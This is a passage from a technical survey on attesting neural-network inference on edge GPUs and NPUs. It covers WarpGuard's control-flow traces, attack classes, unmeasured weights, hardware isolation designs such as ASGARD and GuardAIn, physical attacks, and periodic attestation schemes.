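1. The program calls a function such as cudaLaunchKernel. The call specifies the kernel, the number of threads and the kernel's arguments, which include the addresses of the image and the weights.
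2. Nvidia's CUDA runtime picks the version of the kernel compiled for this GPU and copies it to GPU memory.
3. The driver translates the request into commands and writes them to an area of memory called the pushbuffer. It then adds their address and length to a queue.
4. The driver writes to a "doorbell", which notifies the GPU of new work.
5. The GPU reads the queue entry, fetches the commands and starts the kernel.

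A CPU trace shows only the call in step 1, because the CPU treats a GPU kernel's code as data and never jumps to it. An attacker can therefore swap one kernel for another without changing any CPU jumps.

### One record for 32 threads

A kernel's threads execute the same program on different data, in groups of 32 called warps. According to Nvidia's *Advanced Kernel Programming*, a warp executes one common instruction at a time. If 10 threads take one side of a branch and 22 take the other, the warp diverges. It runs the two sides separately and disables the threads not on the current side.

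Recording every thread would produce a very large trace. If a kernel has 16,384 threads and each passes through 100 blocks of code, the trace would contain about 1.6 million records. At 16 bytes per record, the size WarpGuard uses, it would take up about 26 MB.

WarpGuard instead has one active thread write each record for its whole warp, which reduces the trace to 51,200 records, or 0.8 MB. When threads in a warp diverge, each group writes its own records, so the trace still includes every path that any thread took.

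Each record identifies the code block, the warp, the part of the GPU that ran it, and the threads that were active. The verifier uses this information to sort the mixed stream of records into separate paths. To reduce the volume further, WarpGuard can record only the first code block of each function.

WarpGuard records execution using two existing tools, DynamoRIO for the CPU and NVBit for the GPU. Both modify compiled programs at run time, so WarpGuard also works with closed-source libraries such as TensorRT.

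### Five kinds of attack

Lindenmeier and colleagues divide attacks on a CPU-GPU program into five classes.

| Class | What the attacker does | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Redirects the CPU program | CPU trace |
| B | Redirects a kernel while it runs | GPU trace |
| C | Changes a kernel's code before launch | Hash of the kernel |
| D | Launches a different genuine kernel | Kernels permitted at that call |
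| E | Changes the number or grouping of threads | Settings permitted at that call |

Class B uses return-oriented programming on the GPU. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) showed in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* that buffer overflows in GPU programs make this possible. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a kernel that multiplies a matrix by a vector. The kernel uses an argument, *n*, to calculate how many values to copy into a fixed-size array, but doesn't check that they fit. If *n* is too large, the extra values overwrite a return address, whose location in memory is predictable.

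In class C, an attacker can change a kernel's arithmetic without changing its branches, so that both traces look normal. The hash is then the only evidence of the change. SAGE also detects altered kernel code, but checks it only before the kernel runs.

Class E works because kernels often use the number of threads to divide up their data. In the matrix example, the wrong thread count changes how many values each thread processes and where it reads them, but every jump remains valid.

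### A combined graph and a launch policy

Before the robot leaves the factory, the manufacturer uses an intact copy of the software to prepare three things for the verifier:

- The control-flow graph of the CPU program.
- A control-flow graph for each kernel, indexed by a hash of the kernel's code.
- A launch policy for each place in the CPU program that launches a kernel. The policy lists the kernels and thread settings allowed at that call site.

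Together they form one graph, in which the launch policies connect the CPU program to the kernels.

On the robot, a trusted program called the prover intercepts every launch and sends the verifier a launch record:

(*c*, *h*, *g*, *s*)

Here *c* is a counter that increases with each launch, *h* is the kernel's hash, *g* is the thread settings, and *s* identifies the CPU thread and the call site. The prover labels the GPU records with the same counter, so the verifier can match each record to its launch. The verifier issues one fresh challenge for the whole session.

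### A genuine kernel at the wrong call site

Suppose the robot has an obstacle detector and a docking model that looks only for the charging station. For simplicity, each model is a single kernel. The program launches the detector from call site 12 with 64 groups of 256 threads. The policy allows only the detector's kernel at that call site.

While the robot is driving, an attacker uses a memory error to replace the address of the detector's kernel with that of the docking kernel. The program reaches call site 12 as usual, and the GPU runs the docking model, which reports no obstacle. If this is launch 108, the prover sends

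(108, hash of docking kernel, 64 × 256, thread 3 at call site 12).

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the CPU program follow a permitted path? | Pass |
| Is there a policy for call site 12? | Pass |
| Is the kernel one that the manufacturer released? | Pass |
| Does the policy allow this kernel at call site 12? | **Fail** |
| Does the policy allow these thread settings? | Pass |
| Did the docking kernel follow its own graph? | Pass |

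Only the fourth check fails. Separate attestation of the CPU and the GPU would miss the attack, because both followed permitted paths.

A real network uses many kernels. If an inference library launches all the layers from one loop, the policy for that call site has to allow every kernel in the network. An attacker could then change the kernels' order without violating the policy. The counter preserves the order of launches, so a stricter verifier could compare the whole sequence with the expected one.

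### Speed on a Jetson board

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested eight TensorRT models on a Jetson Orin Nano. Recording every code block made inference 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the first block of each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times. With only those blocks recorded, ResNet-50, an image classifier, processed 82.1 images per second, and MobileNet, an object detector, processed 104.9.

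The table converts the results for two models into average time per image. The times without tracing follow from the reported slowdowns.

| Recording | ResNet-50 | YOLOv3-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 ms | 38 ms |
| First block of each function | 12 ms | At most 260 ms |
| Every code block | 49 ms | 4.5 s |

YOLOv3-Tiny detects objects, which the robot must do to avoid obstacles. With every block recorded, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 4.5 metres between results. Lindenmeier and colleagues' description of WarpGuard's overhead as "moderate" fits only the function-level figures.

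Much of the delay comes from the instrumentation tools. In small test programs, DynamoRIO and NVBit each slowed execution by a factor of up to about five, even when NVBit's inserted code recorded nothing. NVBit has to save and restore the program's state around every inserted call, according to Nvidia's *NVBit* page. Nvidia also describes NVBit there as a research prototype with no guarantee of support, so a manufacturer would probably need to replace it before selling a product.

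NVBit also has to modify each kernel before its first launch. One program in SPECaccel, a set of GPU benchmarks designed for servers, normally ran in 0.56 seconds but took 63.7 seconds to prepare. Another, which launched the same kernel 1,000 times, normally ran in 17.8 seconds and took only 0.7 seconds to prepare. A robot that runs the same network all day is more like the second program. Recording every block made that program 2.4 times slower, compared with an average of 39.3 times across the benchmarks.

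Trace size was also a problem for YOLOv3-Tiny and an image-enlarging model. They produced 1.2 million and 3.2 million records per launch (about 19 and 51 MB), while the other six models produced between 1,700 and 42,000. The CPU could not forward the records fast enough and the verifier had no processing power to spare, so faster instrumentation alone would not solve the problem.

### When a GPU trace is worth its cost

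Some kernels contain no returns and no jumps to computed addresses. If the code of such a kernel is intact, it can only follow its own control-flow graph, so checking its path adds nothing to checking its hash. These kernels may be common, since *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found no returns or computed jumps to protect in 86 of 125 classifications of GPU binaries. A prover could skip such kernels and trace only the rest, though neither team measured how much time this would save.

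Santos-Grueiro's system is unrelated to Nvidia's system of the same name. It checks returns and computed jumps on the GPU itself and stops the program before an invalid one takes effect. The system appeared a month before Lindenmeier and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no such protection existed for GPUs. In tests with corrupted return addresses and jump targets, it blocked the attacks at the places it protected.

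Detecting the memory error that makes such attacks possible may add even less overhead. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 13% across 44 GPU programs, including large language models. Detecting errors locally does not give a remote verifier a record of what ran, but it may be the better use of limited computing power for a robot that must react quickly.

### A hash engine or a hardware trace

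The GPU could send the verifier a short hash of the trace instead of the trace itself. Lindenmeier and colleagues decided against this, partly because hashes have the same drawbacks on GPUs as on microcontrollers. A hash does not show where an attack began, and the verifier often cannot compute all the valid hashes in advance. The researchers also found that the time taken to compute the hash on a GPU affected real-time performance. With only a hash, the verifier also cannot check a long-running kernel in stages.

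One proposal is to include a cryptographic hash engine in future GPUs, which would reduce the delay. Computing valid hashes in advance may be easier for neural networks than for other programs, because a plain feed-forward network takes nearly the same path for every input. The manufacturer could record the expected hashes on an intact board. Each warp would need its own hash because warps can run in a different order each time, and the hash would have to leave out the warp's location on the GPU.

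They also propose having the GPU write the addresses of executed code directly to protected CPU memory. This would preserve every detail but would not make the trace smaller. At YOLOv3-Tiny's normal speed, even one traced launch per image would produce about 500 MB per second in WarpGuard's format. A verifier inside the robot might handle that rate, but a mobile connection would be too slow to send the trace to a remote verifier.

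Suitable hardware already exists for the CPU. Lindenmeier and colleagues cite earlier systems that used the tracing circuits in Intel and Arm processors with overheads below 5%.

### What the prototype leaves open

WarpGuard's prototype collects CPU traces but does not yet verify them. It also has no launch policies, so the verifier only prints a list of launches for somebody to inspect. In the docking example, the attack would go unnoticed unless that person spotted the wrong kernel. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that the design detects attacks of classes C, D and E, but the only attack they tested was in class B.

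In that test, a buffer overflow redirected a return to a function that added 10 to a value instead of 1. The verifier immediately found the invalid jump. However, Lindenmeier and colleagues had added an unused call to this function so that WarpGuard would instrument it. Without that call, the function would have written no records.

Other attacks could go undetected. The recording code runs at the start of each code block, so a return to the middle of a block would skip it. Function-level recording causes much less slowdown but misses more attacks, because it records only jumps that land at the start of a function. The verifier also accepts a return to any place that could have called the function, whereas C-FLAT matches each return with its own call.

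An attacker may also be able to alter the evidence. The GPU writes its trace to a buffer that the attested kernel can overwrite, so a hijacked kernel could erase the records of its own attack. Lindenmeier and colleagues respond that the buffer is hard to find and that the prover can empty it more often, but they acknowledge that this protection is only probabilistic. The prover has a similar weakness. It runs inside the application's process, so an attacker who can write to the application's memory might change the launch records.

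WarpGuard's kernel hash is also weak because it uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash not designed to resist deliberate collisions. Its steps can be reversed, so an attacker could work forwards from an altered kernel and backwards from the genuine hash until both reach the same intermediate value. With enough harmless filler instructions to vary, this would take about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts in each direction, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

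An attacker may not need a collision. Lindenmeier and colleagues state that the hash covers "all instruction bytes", but their description of the design includes only each instruction's position and opcode. The opcode is the type of operation, such as "add", which NVBit supplies as a text string, as eunomia-dev's *NVBit Tutorial* shows. If the hash covers only these two items, an attacker could change the constant in a comparison from 0.5 to 0.99 without changing the hash. A SHA-256 hash of the complete instructions would fix both problems, and the prover would need to compute it only once per kernel. However, it would miss code that an attacker changed after the hash was computed. Writable GPU memory can also hold executable code, and WarpGuard excludes attacks that inject new code there.

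WarpGuard's trust in the CUDA runtime is also a strong assumption. *VUDA* (2026) explains that the driver's user-mode part, which runs with the application's privileges, writes commands to GPU-accessible memory and rings the doorbell itself. An attacker who controls the application might therefore submit work to the GPU without making the call that WarpGuard intercepts.

### The weights are not measured

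None of WarpGuard's evidence covers the weights. The launch record contains the kernel's hash and thread settings, the GPU trace contains positions in the code, and the CPU program's hash covers only its code. The weights are data in a separate buffer, and the launch record omits even that buffer's address.

The policy can therefore distinguish the obstacle detector from the docking model only if they use different kernels or thread settings. If the robot had one detector for indoors and another for outdoors, with the same architecture but different weights, both could use identical kernels. An attacker could swap one detector for the other by changing one address, and every check in the docking example would pass.

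Nvidia's *Refitting an Engine* describes how an application can load new weights into a finished TensorRT engine if the developer enabled this option when building it. The new weights must match the old ones in number, data type and layout. According to PyTorch's *Weight Refit*, this skips kernel selection and only copies the new values, which is typically 80% to 95% faster than rebuilding the engine. Malware in the application could use the same function to replace the weights without changing the kernels or launch settings.

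Hardware faults can also alter weights. In 2025, *GPUHammer* demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU. It flipped up to eight bits and reduced the accuracy of machine learning models by up to 80%. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data on the GPU, arguing that nobody had shown them to be practical. *GPUHammer* suggests that they can be, although the A6000 uses a different type of memory from the Jetson.

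The launch record also omits the other arguments, such as *n* in the matrix example. A smaller *n* could make the kernel skip part of the matrix, just as the wrong number of threads could. The verifier would not detect this, because it checks whether each jump is valid, not how many times a loop runs.

WarpGuard therefore provides partial evidence that the intended operations ran, but none about the weights, and it does not connect the reported result to the run. The prover could partly address this by adding the arguments to the launch record, since it already reads the thread settings from the structure that holds both. Memory addresses may change every time the program starts, so the prover would have to translate them into descriptions such as "the detector's weights, measured at loading". Trusted software would still need to hash the buffer that holds the weights and prevent later changes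 to it.

### What an NPU's command stream could show

A fixed-function NPU can't run recording code, so WarpGuard's GPU method has no equivalent there. However, the CPU gives the NPU its work as a list of commands, which trusted software can examine before the run starts.

Herring (2025) presents a Linux driver for two such processors, Arm's Ethos-U65 and Ethos-U85. The driver is now part of the Linux kernel's *accel* subsystem. Both chips start a run the same way as the Ethos-U55. Before a run starts, the driver checks the application's request in two steps.

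1. The application submits a command stream. The driver copies it to a buffer that the application cannot access and examines the commands as it copies them.
2. The application assigns a buffer to each memory region that the commands use, such as one for the weights. The driver checks that each buffer is large enough.

The driver checks memory use because the hardware does not limit which memory these NPUs can read and write. It already has most of the information needed to produce evidence for a verifier, but it does not do so.

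The commands include convolution, pooling and elementwise operations, along with settings such as layer sizes and the location of the weights. The driver's command stream has no branches, so the NPU executes it from beginning to end. A single hash of the driver's copy of the stream would therefore cover all the operations and their order. The hash would also change if two convolution layers of the same size were swapped, because the stream specifies where each layer's weights are. A log of function calls on a microcontroller could miss that swap.

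The driver could compute this hash once, when it copies the stream. For each inference, it would need to report only a counter, the hashes of the stream and the weights, and whether the run finished without an error. This report would take fewer than 100 bytes, compared with 19 MB for one launch of YOLOv3-Tiny on the GPU. The method could also work for a closed NPU with an undocumented command format, because hashing a stream does not require understanding it. But the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer that the stream contained the intended operations.

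As on the GPU, the command stream does not contain the weights. The application chooses the weight buffer for each run and can normally write to it at any time. The driver would have to hash the buffer, block the application's access to it and reject any run that would write to it. Herring's driver can already create buffers that the application cannot map into its memory, and it already records which regions each command stream writes to.

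Such a record would show which tasks the driver sent to the NPU and that the NPU reported finishing them, but not whether the arithmetic was correct. It would also depend entirely on the operating system. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for larger NPUs, points out that an attacker who controls the host can add, remove or reorder the NPU's tasks, so it has the NPU verify them.

Even a driver written in good faith can have flaws. In May 2026, Bilal submitted a fix (*accel/ethosu*, 2026) for the driver code that copies and checks command streams. If a stream ended halfway through a two-word command, the driver would write past the end of its buffer. Attestation code in the same driver would share its memory, so an attacker who exploited such an error might be able to forge the record.

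## Hardware that protects or attests an accelerator

If an attacker controls the operating system, its driver cannot give trustworthy evidence about an NPU. The weights are also exposed, because the CPU and accelerator share memory on most edge chips. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) tested ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DistilBERT-Tiny on a Jetson AGX Xavier. Software with administrator rights recovered every weight exactly, without exploiting any flaw. The test covered only reading, but software with that much access can usually write to memory as well.

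Hardware can isolate the accelerator and its memory from the operating system. Most designs of this kind aim to keep the weights secret, but a verifier needs evidence of which weights the device used. Even if a manufacturer encrypts its weights perfectly, malware could run a different model on the same NPU. Secrecy is also not required for attestation, since a device could prove that it ran a model whose weights are public.

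### A virtual machine with its own NPU

A hypervisor can divide a chip into virtual machines, each with its own operating system and memory. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues gave one protected virtual machine sole use of the NPU on the Rockchip RK3588S, a chip already on sale. They extended pKVM, a small trusted hypervisor for Android, and left Rockchip's and Arm's own software unchanged.

1. The chip verifies the hypervisor at start-up. Before any ordinary software runs, the hypervisor takes control of the NPU's reset and of every IOMMU, a circuit that limits which memory a device can access.
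2. The ordinary operating system loads the protected virtual machine. It starts only if the model provider has signed its software and the manufacturer's lock on the device is still in place.
3. The platform gives the virtual machine an attestation key. The virtual machine uses this key to identify itself to the model provider, which then sends the model over an encrypted connection.
4. The hypervisor assigns the NPU to the virtual machine and lets it access only that machine's memory. It resets the NPU whenever the assignment changes.
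5. The robot's application sends an image through shared memory and receives the result the same way.

The model provider learns that a genuine virtual machine received the weights. But the result in step 5 is unsigned, so malware in the application could replace it without a remote verifier noticing. The virtual machine could probably sign a nonce, the model's hash and the output, much as VECODI does, because it holds the weights, controls the NPU and has a signing key. Moon and colleagues do not propose this because they set out to prevent theft.

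Moon and colleagues' aim also affects how they judge attacks. The ordinary operating system still delivers the NPU's interrupts and could send one early, so the virtual machine would start the next operation on incomplete results. They consider this unlikely to reveal the weights, but it would be a serious problem for attestation, because the virtual machine could sign a wrong result even though its weights and program were intact. They suggest that the hypervisor could check whether each interrupt is genuine, a check that a proof of execution would need.

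With the protection, MobileNetV1 ran only 2.01% slower than without it, and more than four times as fast as with an earlier method that disguises the weights before an unprotected NPU uses them. The slowdown is greater when a network contains operations that the NPU does not support, because each return to the CPU involves the ordinary operating system. Moon and colleagues reduced the slowdown for one small text generator from 33.88% to 3.26% by grouping these operations together.

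The trusted computing base is harder to keep small. The hypervisor needed only slightly more than 2,000 additional lines of code, but the virtual machine takes up 17.4 MB. It includes a Linux kernel and Rockchip's closed-source NPU software, and a verifier would have to trust both.

### Decrypting weights as the NPU reads them

The STM32N6 is a microcontroller with an NPU called Neural-ART. According to STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU*, the weights can stay encrypted in external flash, and the NPU decrypts them as it reads them. Decryption adds only three or four clock cycles of latency. A trusted application loads a 128-bit key into the NPU before inference. The cipher also depends on the memory address, so encrypted weights won't decrypt correctly if an attacker moves them elsewhere. STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* describes the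 cipher's 12 rounds as a compromise between security and latency.

Decrypted weights normally stay inside the NPU. However, the CPU cannot decrypt weights, so when a layer has to run on the CPU, the NPU first writes that layer's decrypted weights to working memory.

This feature gives a verifier no evidence about the model, because it involves no hash or signature. The NPU also accepts unencrypted weights, so malware that controls it could run another model without knowing the key. Encrypting data twice with the same settings restores the original, so malware that can use the NPU while the key is loaded could also make it decrypt the manufacturer's weights or encrypt the attacker's. The chip's firewalls would have to block ordinary software from accessing the NPU.

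One advantage of the encrypted file for attestation is that it is already in the layout that the NPU reads. Trusted software could hash it in flash and compare the result with a reference value, without exposing the weights. The signed report would also have to identify the key, because the same file decrypts to different weights under a different key.

Tessera, Naskar's design, would add a decryption circuit to chips whose CPU and NPU share memory. It exists only on paper. It uses the AES cipher in counter mode:

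*W* = *C* ⊕ *S*

Here *C* is the encrypted data in memory, *W* the decrypted weights, and *S* a string of bits that the circuit computes from the secret key and the address. The circuit can compute *S* while it waits for *C* to arrive. On the Jetson, a memory access took 43.2 nanoseconds and encryption in software took 16.8. Naskar projects that a finished chip would keep about 98% of its memory bandwidth.

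Counter-mode encryption hides the weights but does not detect changes to them. An attacker who knows neither the key nor the original value can flip a bit of an encrypted weight, and the same bit of the decrypted weight flips too. For example, if an 8-bit weight is 73, or 01001001 in binary, flipping the first bit gives 11001001, which is −55 in two's complement. With a scale of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.73 to −0.55.

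Naskar calls this "a security-critical gap" and proposes a message authentication code for each block of weights. A hash tree would protect these codes, with its root in a secure part of the chip. That part already checks the application's signing certificate before it releases the decryption key. It makes this check locally, so the model's developer knows which device can decrypt the weights but receives no evidence that the device ran them.

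### Detecting changes in the accelerator's memory

Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *SecNPU*, combine encryption with a check for changes. Their NPU has its own memory chips, which an attacker may be able to read or alter. Whenever the NPU writes a block of data to memory, it also stores

*T* = MAC(*K*, *C* ‖ *a* ‖ *v*),

where *K* is a secret key, *C* the encrypted block, *a* its address and *v* a counter that increases with each write. When the NPU reads the block again, it recomputes *T* and compares the two values. A changed bit in *C* causes a mismatch. The address prevents an attacker from moving a valid block to another place, and the counter prevents them from restoring an old one.

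Peng and colleagues simulated this on an NPU modelled on Google's first Tensor Processing Unit. Inference took 13.3% longer than without protection, compared with 38.0% and 70.9% for two earlier designs that left some or all of the checks to the CPU. The added circuits increased the NPU's area by 1.63% and its power consumption by 6.6%.

SecNPU gets part of its speed by delaying checks. When a language model starts, SecNPU computes the first token of the answer while the authentication codes are still arriving from the CPU, and verifies the initial data afterwards. A device that acted on or signed the first token before that check would be relying on unverified data.

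The codes can show that the weights have not changed since loading, but not that they were the right weights, and Peng and colleagues describe no signed report for a remote verifier. They assume that attackers may control the operating system and start data transfers. If malware loaded its own model, the NPU might protect that model just as well as the genuine one. SecNPU would therefore be most useful with a trusted program that measured the weights at loading, because the NPU could then detect any later change.

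### Evidence from the NPU's firmware

GuardAIn, the successor to *Ascend-CC*, uses a root of trust inside the accelerator. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues implemented it on Huawei's Ascend 910A, an NPU for data centres. They only had to change the chip's firmware and software, because it already contains a secret key from the factory and general-purpose CPU cores with instructions for fast encryption.

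The design involves a model provider, a user with private data and a cloud company that neither of them trusts. The cloud company's computer, the host, controls the NPU. A run has five steps.

1. The NPU sends the provider and the user a signed measurement of its firmware, and it agrees on a separate secret key with each of them.
2. The provider encrypts the weights and the operators, which are the programs for the model's layers, and computes authentication codes for them. It combines the operators' codes, in order, into a single code that it also sends to the user.
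3. With their own key, the user authenticates this combined code and a list of the addresses where the host has placed the operators.
4. When the host starts the model, the NPU blocks the host's access to the memory. It then checks that the scheduled tasks match the list of addresses and that the right operators are stored there, and it stops if anything differs.
5. The NPU decrypts the weights and the user's data, runs the model and encrypts the output with the user's key.

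Only the NPU shares the user's key, and its firmware runs the model only after the checks succeed. A valid output is therefore evidence that the intended operators ran in the intended order. It serves much the same purpose as a signed statement naming the model, which the user does not receive.

The attestation is weaker evidence about the weights, because the combined code covers only the operators. The weights have an authentication code under the provider's key, which the user does not hold, so a dishonest provider could supply other weights for the same operators without the user noticing. A robot manufacturer checking its own robots would not have this problem, because it would be both the provider and the verifier.

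GuardAIn's relative overhead falls as the computation gets longer. For GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million weights, GuardAIn added 0.17 seconds to loading. Inference took 16% longer with an input of 50 tokens, but only 0.9% longer with 2,000. The overhead for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights was generally below 0.1%. Edge devices tend to run small networks on short inputs, so 16% is probably the better guide for them.

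Many edge NPUs also lack the hardware GuardAIn needs. The Ethos-U55, for example, has no CPU cores of its own to run an encryption program. A trusted program on the main CPU can make some of the same checks. In *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, a small monitor hashes the code of an NPU task and compares the result with the value the user expects. It also checks that the task will run on the right arrangement of NPU cores. The hardware additions take up less than 1% of the chip's resources. But the monitor checks the code rather than the weights, and it keeps the result on the device.

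Data-centre GPUs already have built-in attestation. Dhar and colleagues list a hardware root of trust, secure boot and remote attestation for Nvidia's H100, but no attestation of the tasks it runs. The H100 also depends on a protected virtual machine on the server's CPU. A verifier can use the GPU's attestation to check that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but evidence about the model has to come from the virtual machine that loads it. An edge board would need similar protection on its own CPU.

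### Attesting a realm on an Arm processor

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an extension for larger Arm processors, could provide this protection. It adds protected virtual machines called realms. The ordinary operating system, the hypervisor and the TrustZone Secure World cannot read a realm's memory.

A realm can give a remote verifier a token with two linked, signed parts. One describes the chip and its firmware. The other contains the verifier's challenge and a measurement of the realm's initial contents. Software in the realm can add later measurements, such as the hash of a model it has just loaded.

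GuaranTEE (Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2024) uses a realm to keep a model private on an edge device and assure its provider that the genuine model is running there. If the weights are part of the realm's initial contents, the token covers them directly. If the realm downloads them later, its software has to add their hash, or the verifier has to know that this software accepts only one model. The token describes the realm rather than a particular inference, so to prove where a result came from, the realm would also have to sign it with a key that the token attests.

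A realm protects software on the CPU, so the accelerator needs separate protection. Moon and colleagues expect that their method of assigning an NPU would also work for realms, and they cite two research systems, ACAI and CAGE, that connect realms to accelerators. An accelerator with its own root of trust could also report its firmware to the realm before receiving any weights. No hardware with CCA was available when Moon and colleagues published their work in early 2025.

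| Design | What it measures or checks | Who signs | What a remote verifier learns about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Hypervisor and virtual machine | The virtual machine, with a key from the platform | The provider knows which virtual machine received the weights |
| Neural-ART encryption | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing |
| Tessera | The application's signing certificate | Nobody | Nothing |
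| SecNPU | Each block of data in memory | Nobody | Nothing |
| sNPU | Code of the NPU task | Nobody | Nothing |
| GuardAIn | Firmware, operators and weights | The NPU signs the firmware measurement | The operators and their order, and the weights if the verifier supplied them |
| CCA realm | The realm's initial contents and later additions | The chip and its trusted firmware | The model's hash, if the measurements include it |

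### What manufacturers can use now

For the STM32N6, STMicroelectronics supplies the decryption hardware and the tools to encrypt a model, but its guide leaves key management and isolation of the NPU to other documents. The example project uses a default key printed in the guide, so a real product would need a different key. To attest the model, a developer would need to write trusted software that hashes the encrypted file, controls the NPU and signs the result.

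Phones can isolate an NPU only coarsely. According to Feng and colleagues, one phone maker can switch the entire NPU into the Secure World, but the complete NPU driver must then run there too, which greatly enlarges the trusted computing base. Such coarse methods reduce performance by 10% to 20%. Other makers reserve one NPU core for secure tasks. Software in the Secure World could hash a model before running it on the isolated hardware, but isolation alone does not produce a report for a remote verifier.

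The Ethos-U leaves attestation to trusted software on the CPU. Copilot+ PCs provide only partial evidence of which model their NPU has loaded, according to the practitioner's note *NPU attestation*.

A Jetson board can check its software at start-up, and a TEE on its CPU can sign the hash of a model file, but neither protects the copy of the weights that the GPU reads. A manufacturer that needs evidence about an accelerator's weights would currently do better with a chip on which it controls the hypervisor. ASGARD demonstrates the necessary isolation on such a chip, but the manufacturer would have to add signed results itself.

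### Physical attacks on memory and keys

An owner who profits from false results may attack the hardware. Memory outside the main chip is the easiest target, because an attacker can connect a probe to the wires or remove the memory chips. Both Moon and colleagues and Feng and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat models. Tessera would keep the weights secret from a probe, but an attacker who could write to memory could still flip bits in the weights. SecNPU's authentication codes would detect those changes. CCA can encrypt a realm's memory, which Moon and colleagues name as one benefit of moving their design to CCA.

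Stealing the attestation key would do more damage than altering the weights. With the key, an attacker could use an ordinary computer to sign the correct hash alongside any result, and the verifier could not tell the forged reports from genuine ones. Well-designed chips therefore never write the key to external memory. Tessera and GuardAIn both keep it in fuses on the chip.

Fault injection can expose secrets inside the chip. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage may cause a processor to skip an instruction. If that instruction checks a signature or sets the boundary between the Normal World and the Secure World, the attacker's software may gain access to the keys. Chip makers often repeat such checks so that one fault is not enough. In 2023, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi defeated this kind of protection on microcontrollers with TrustZone-M by injecting several coordinated faults. They tested four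 chips, two of which had additional countermeasures against fault injection, and achieved four successive faults in about a day on average.

Proofs such as VECODI's assume that nobody attacks the chip physically, so they don't cover fault injection. Voltage sensors can reset the chip when they detect a disturbance, and random delays make it harder to time several faults correctly, but neither makes an attack impossible. A manufacturer can also store the signing key in a separate tamper-resistant chip, but this protects only the key. An attacker who uses a fault to take control of the main processor's measuring code can still send the separate chip a false hash to sign.

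The manufacturer can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each device its own key. An attacker who extracts one key can then impersonate only that device, and the verifier can stop accepting the key once it discovers the theft. If all devices share a key, extracting it from one device undermines the evidence from all of them.

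## Checking continuously on a working device

Even if nobody can steal a device's key, the device gives evidence only about the moments when its root of trust measures something. "Continuous" attestation can mean evidence without gaps, or checks that let the device keep working. These goals conflict, because a heart patch that constantly hashed its memory would have no time to monitor the heart.

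### Malware that leaves before the check

A measurement describes a device's memory at one moment, but the device uses that memory later, and an attacker can change it in between. This interval is called the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of electricity sensors across a city, checked once a day or once per billing cycle. Malware could report false readings between checks and restore the genuine software just before each one.

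Unpredictable requests do not solve this problem, because ordinary software on the patch receives the server's request and starts the attestation program. Malware can restore the original weights before the program runs, and the attacker can return through the same flaw after the check. AttestLLM's periodic checks leave similar gaps between rounds.

### Measurements without a request

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, let the device measure itself on a schedule. The verifier collects the results later.

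1. A timer starts the protected attestation program, which hashes the memory.
2. The program produces the record ⟨*t*, H(*M*), MAC(*K*, *t* ‖ H(*M*))⟩, where *t* is the time, *M* the memory contents and *K* the secret key.
3. The device stores the record in ordinary memory, where each new record replaces the oldest.
4. The server asks for the recent records and checks their times, hashes and authentication codes.

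Malware can delete or alter the records, but it cannot forge them without *K*, and a missing record is a warning. If the patch measures itself every hour and the server collects the records once a day, the patch needs room for 24 of them. Each record holds an 8-byte time, a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte code, so 24 records take up 1,728 bytes.

Software must not be able to change the clock. Otherwise, malware could delete a record that revealed it, set the clock back and remove itself. The device would then take a clean measurement for the same time.

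Collecting records is fast because the device has already done the cryptography. Carpent and colleagues found that a 1 GHz board took 285.6 milliseconds to measure 10 MB but only 0.015 milliseconds to send the stored results.

A fixed schedule tells malware when to leave. ERASMUS can instead use *K* to generate a pseudorandom number *x* after each measurement and set the next interval to

(*x* mod (*U* − *L*)) + *L*,

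where *L* and *U* are the shortest and longest intervals allowed. The timer's value must also stay secret. Malware that notices a measurement still knows that it has at least *L* seconds before the next one, so *L* should be short.

### How often a device can afford a check

If a full check takes *c* seconds and may use a share *s* of the device's time, the interval between checks is *c*/*s*. A change that lasts *d* seconds, at a moment unrelated to the schedule, is detected with a probability of about

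*P* = *d* / (*c*/*s*),

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a robot needs 4 seconds to hash its vision model and can spend 1% of its time on checks. It can run one check every 400 seconds, so it has a 15% chance of detecting a change that lasts a minute.

| Share of time | Interval | 10-second change | 60-second change | 10-minute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 s | 2.5% | 15% | 100% |
| 5% | 80 s | 12.5% | 75% | 100% |
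| 10% | 40 s | 25% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who has to repeat the change is more likely to be caught. At the 1% share, ten separate one-minute changes would all escape detection only about 20% of the time.

Faster hashing helps, but not against very short changes. Hashing the heart patch's network in software on the Cortex-M33 takes about 116 milliseconds, so using 1% of processor time allows a check every 11.6 seconds. An attacker who altered the weights for a single 9-millisecond run would still escape detection more than 99.9% of the time.

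To detect every change, the device would have to start each measurement before the fastest possible malware could finish its work. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues assume that such malware needs a million clock cycles, which they consider generous because malware that only switches an output pin could finish much sooner. VRASED takes 3.6 million cycles to measure 4 KB, so the device would have less than 22% of its time left for its main task.

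Frequent checks also drain the battery. *MADEA* (2025) reports that one check on an MSP430 uses 0.009 milliwatt-hours (mWh). A check every five minutes would use 946 mWh a year, and a check every minute would use 4,730 mWh. A typical coin cell holds roughly 700 mWh, so even the slower schedule would empty it in about nine months. MADEA saves most of this energy by attesting a device only after a network monitor detects a suspicious packet, but it therefore depends on the monitor to detect the attack.

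### Recording every write

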